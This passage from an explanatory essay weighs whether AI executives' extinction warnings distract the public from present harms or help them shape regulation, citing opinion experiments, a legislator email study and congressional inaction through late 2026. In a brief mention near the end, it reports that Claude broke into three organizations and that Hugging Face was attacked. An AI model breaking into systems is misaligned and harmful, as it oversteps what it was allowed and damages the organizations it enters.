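If the distraction theory is right, people who hear about extinction will worry less about discrimination or misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

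People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about harms that AI already causes than about extinction. The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory. With this many participants, Hoes and Gilardi are unlikely to have missed a large effect. An equal split among the three experiments and the four groups in each would have put 900 people in every group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. They could have missed a smaller distraction effect.

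Reading a few headlines once is also very different from hearing the same warning for three years. The distraction theory may apply more to lawmakers than to voters, and an experiment on individual worry doesn't measure how legislators divide their time. A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence can't use that hearing to discuss hiring software.

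Warnings about harm that is already happening can make people want tougher rules for AI in general. In *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (2024), Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke studied AI in American election campaigns through a survey and two experiments covering 7,635 people in all. Participants who learned that campaigns had used AI to deceive voters became more supportive of stopping AI development, but they barely turned against the party responsible. If the public responds to break-ins in the same way, one developer's failure may harm the whole industry more than it harms that developer. Companies would then have a reason to want their competitors' failures kept quiet as well as their own.

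In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a policy organization to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI, randomly varying whether the message told a story or gave expert information. Stories were at least as effective as expert information at getting legislators to engage, which mostly meant clicking on links. This suggests that an executive with a frightening story can get legislators' attention without much technical evidence. But clicking on a link doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and none of these three studies tested whether people who hear a warning go on to prefer rules that favour the company giving it.

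### What lawmakers did

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, more than three years after Altman and Amodei asked senators for tests or licences. California, New York and Illinois had acted, but none created the kind of licence Altman had requested. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit in his November essay.

If developers meant their warnings to create a barrier against smaller competitors, the warnings had so far failed. That failure doesn't rule out the motive, but executives who learn that a plan isn't working should eventually try something else, and Amodei asked for stricter rules in November than he had in September. The lack of federal law fits somewhat better with the theory that developers want to avoid regulation, because they could ask for strict rules, win credit for asking, and keep selling their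 models without them. But developers with that aim should have become quieter after the midterm elections, and instead they became louder.

Officials responded faster to events than to predictions. Members of Congress wrote to Amodei 11 days after Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organizations, and the White House demanded incident reports on the day of its October disclosure. No executive's forecast of extinction had drawn such a quick response. The earlier warnings may have helped officials see a break-in as the start of something worse rather than another hacking case, but officials would probably have reacted to the attack on Hugging Face even if no one had mentioned extinction.

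Some investors considering Anthropic's shares worried about "a potential regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress next year", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. If they had expected regulation to bring Anthropic its competitors' customers, they should have welcomed it. They may have had other rules in mind, such as limits on data centres, but their worry is some evidence that they saw regulation as a cost to Anthropic, even though the company was asking for it.
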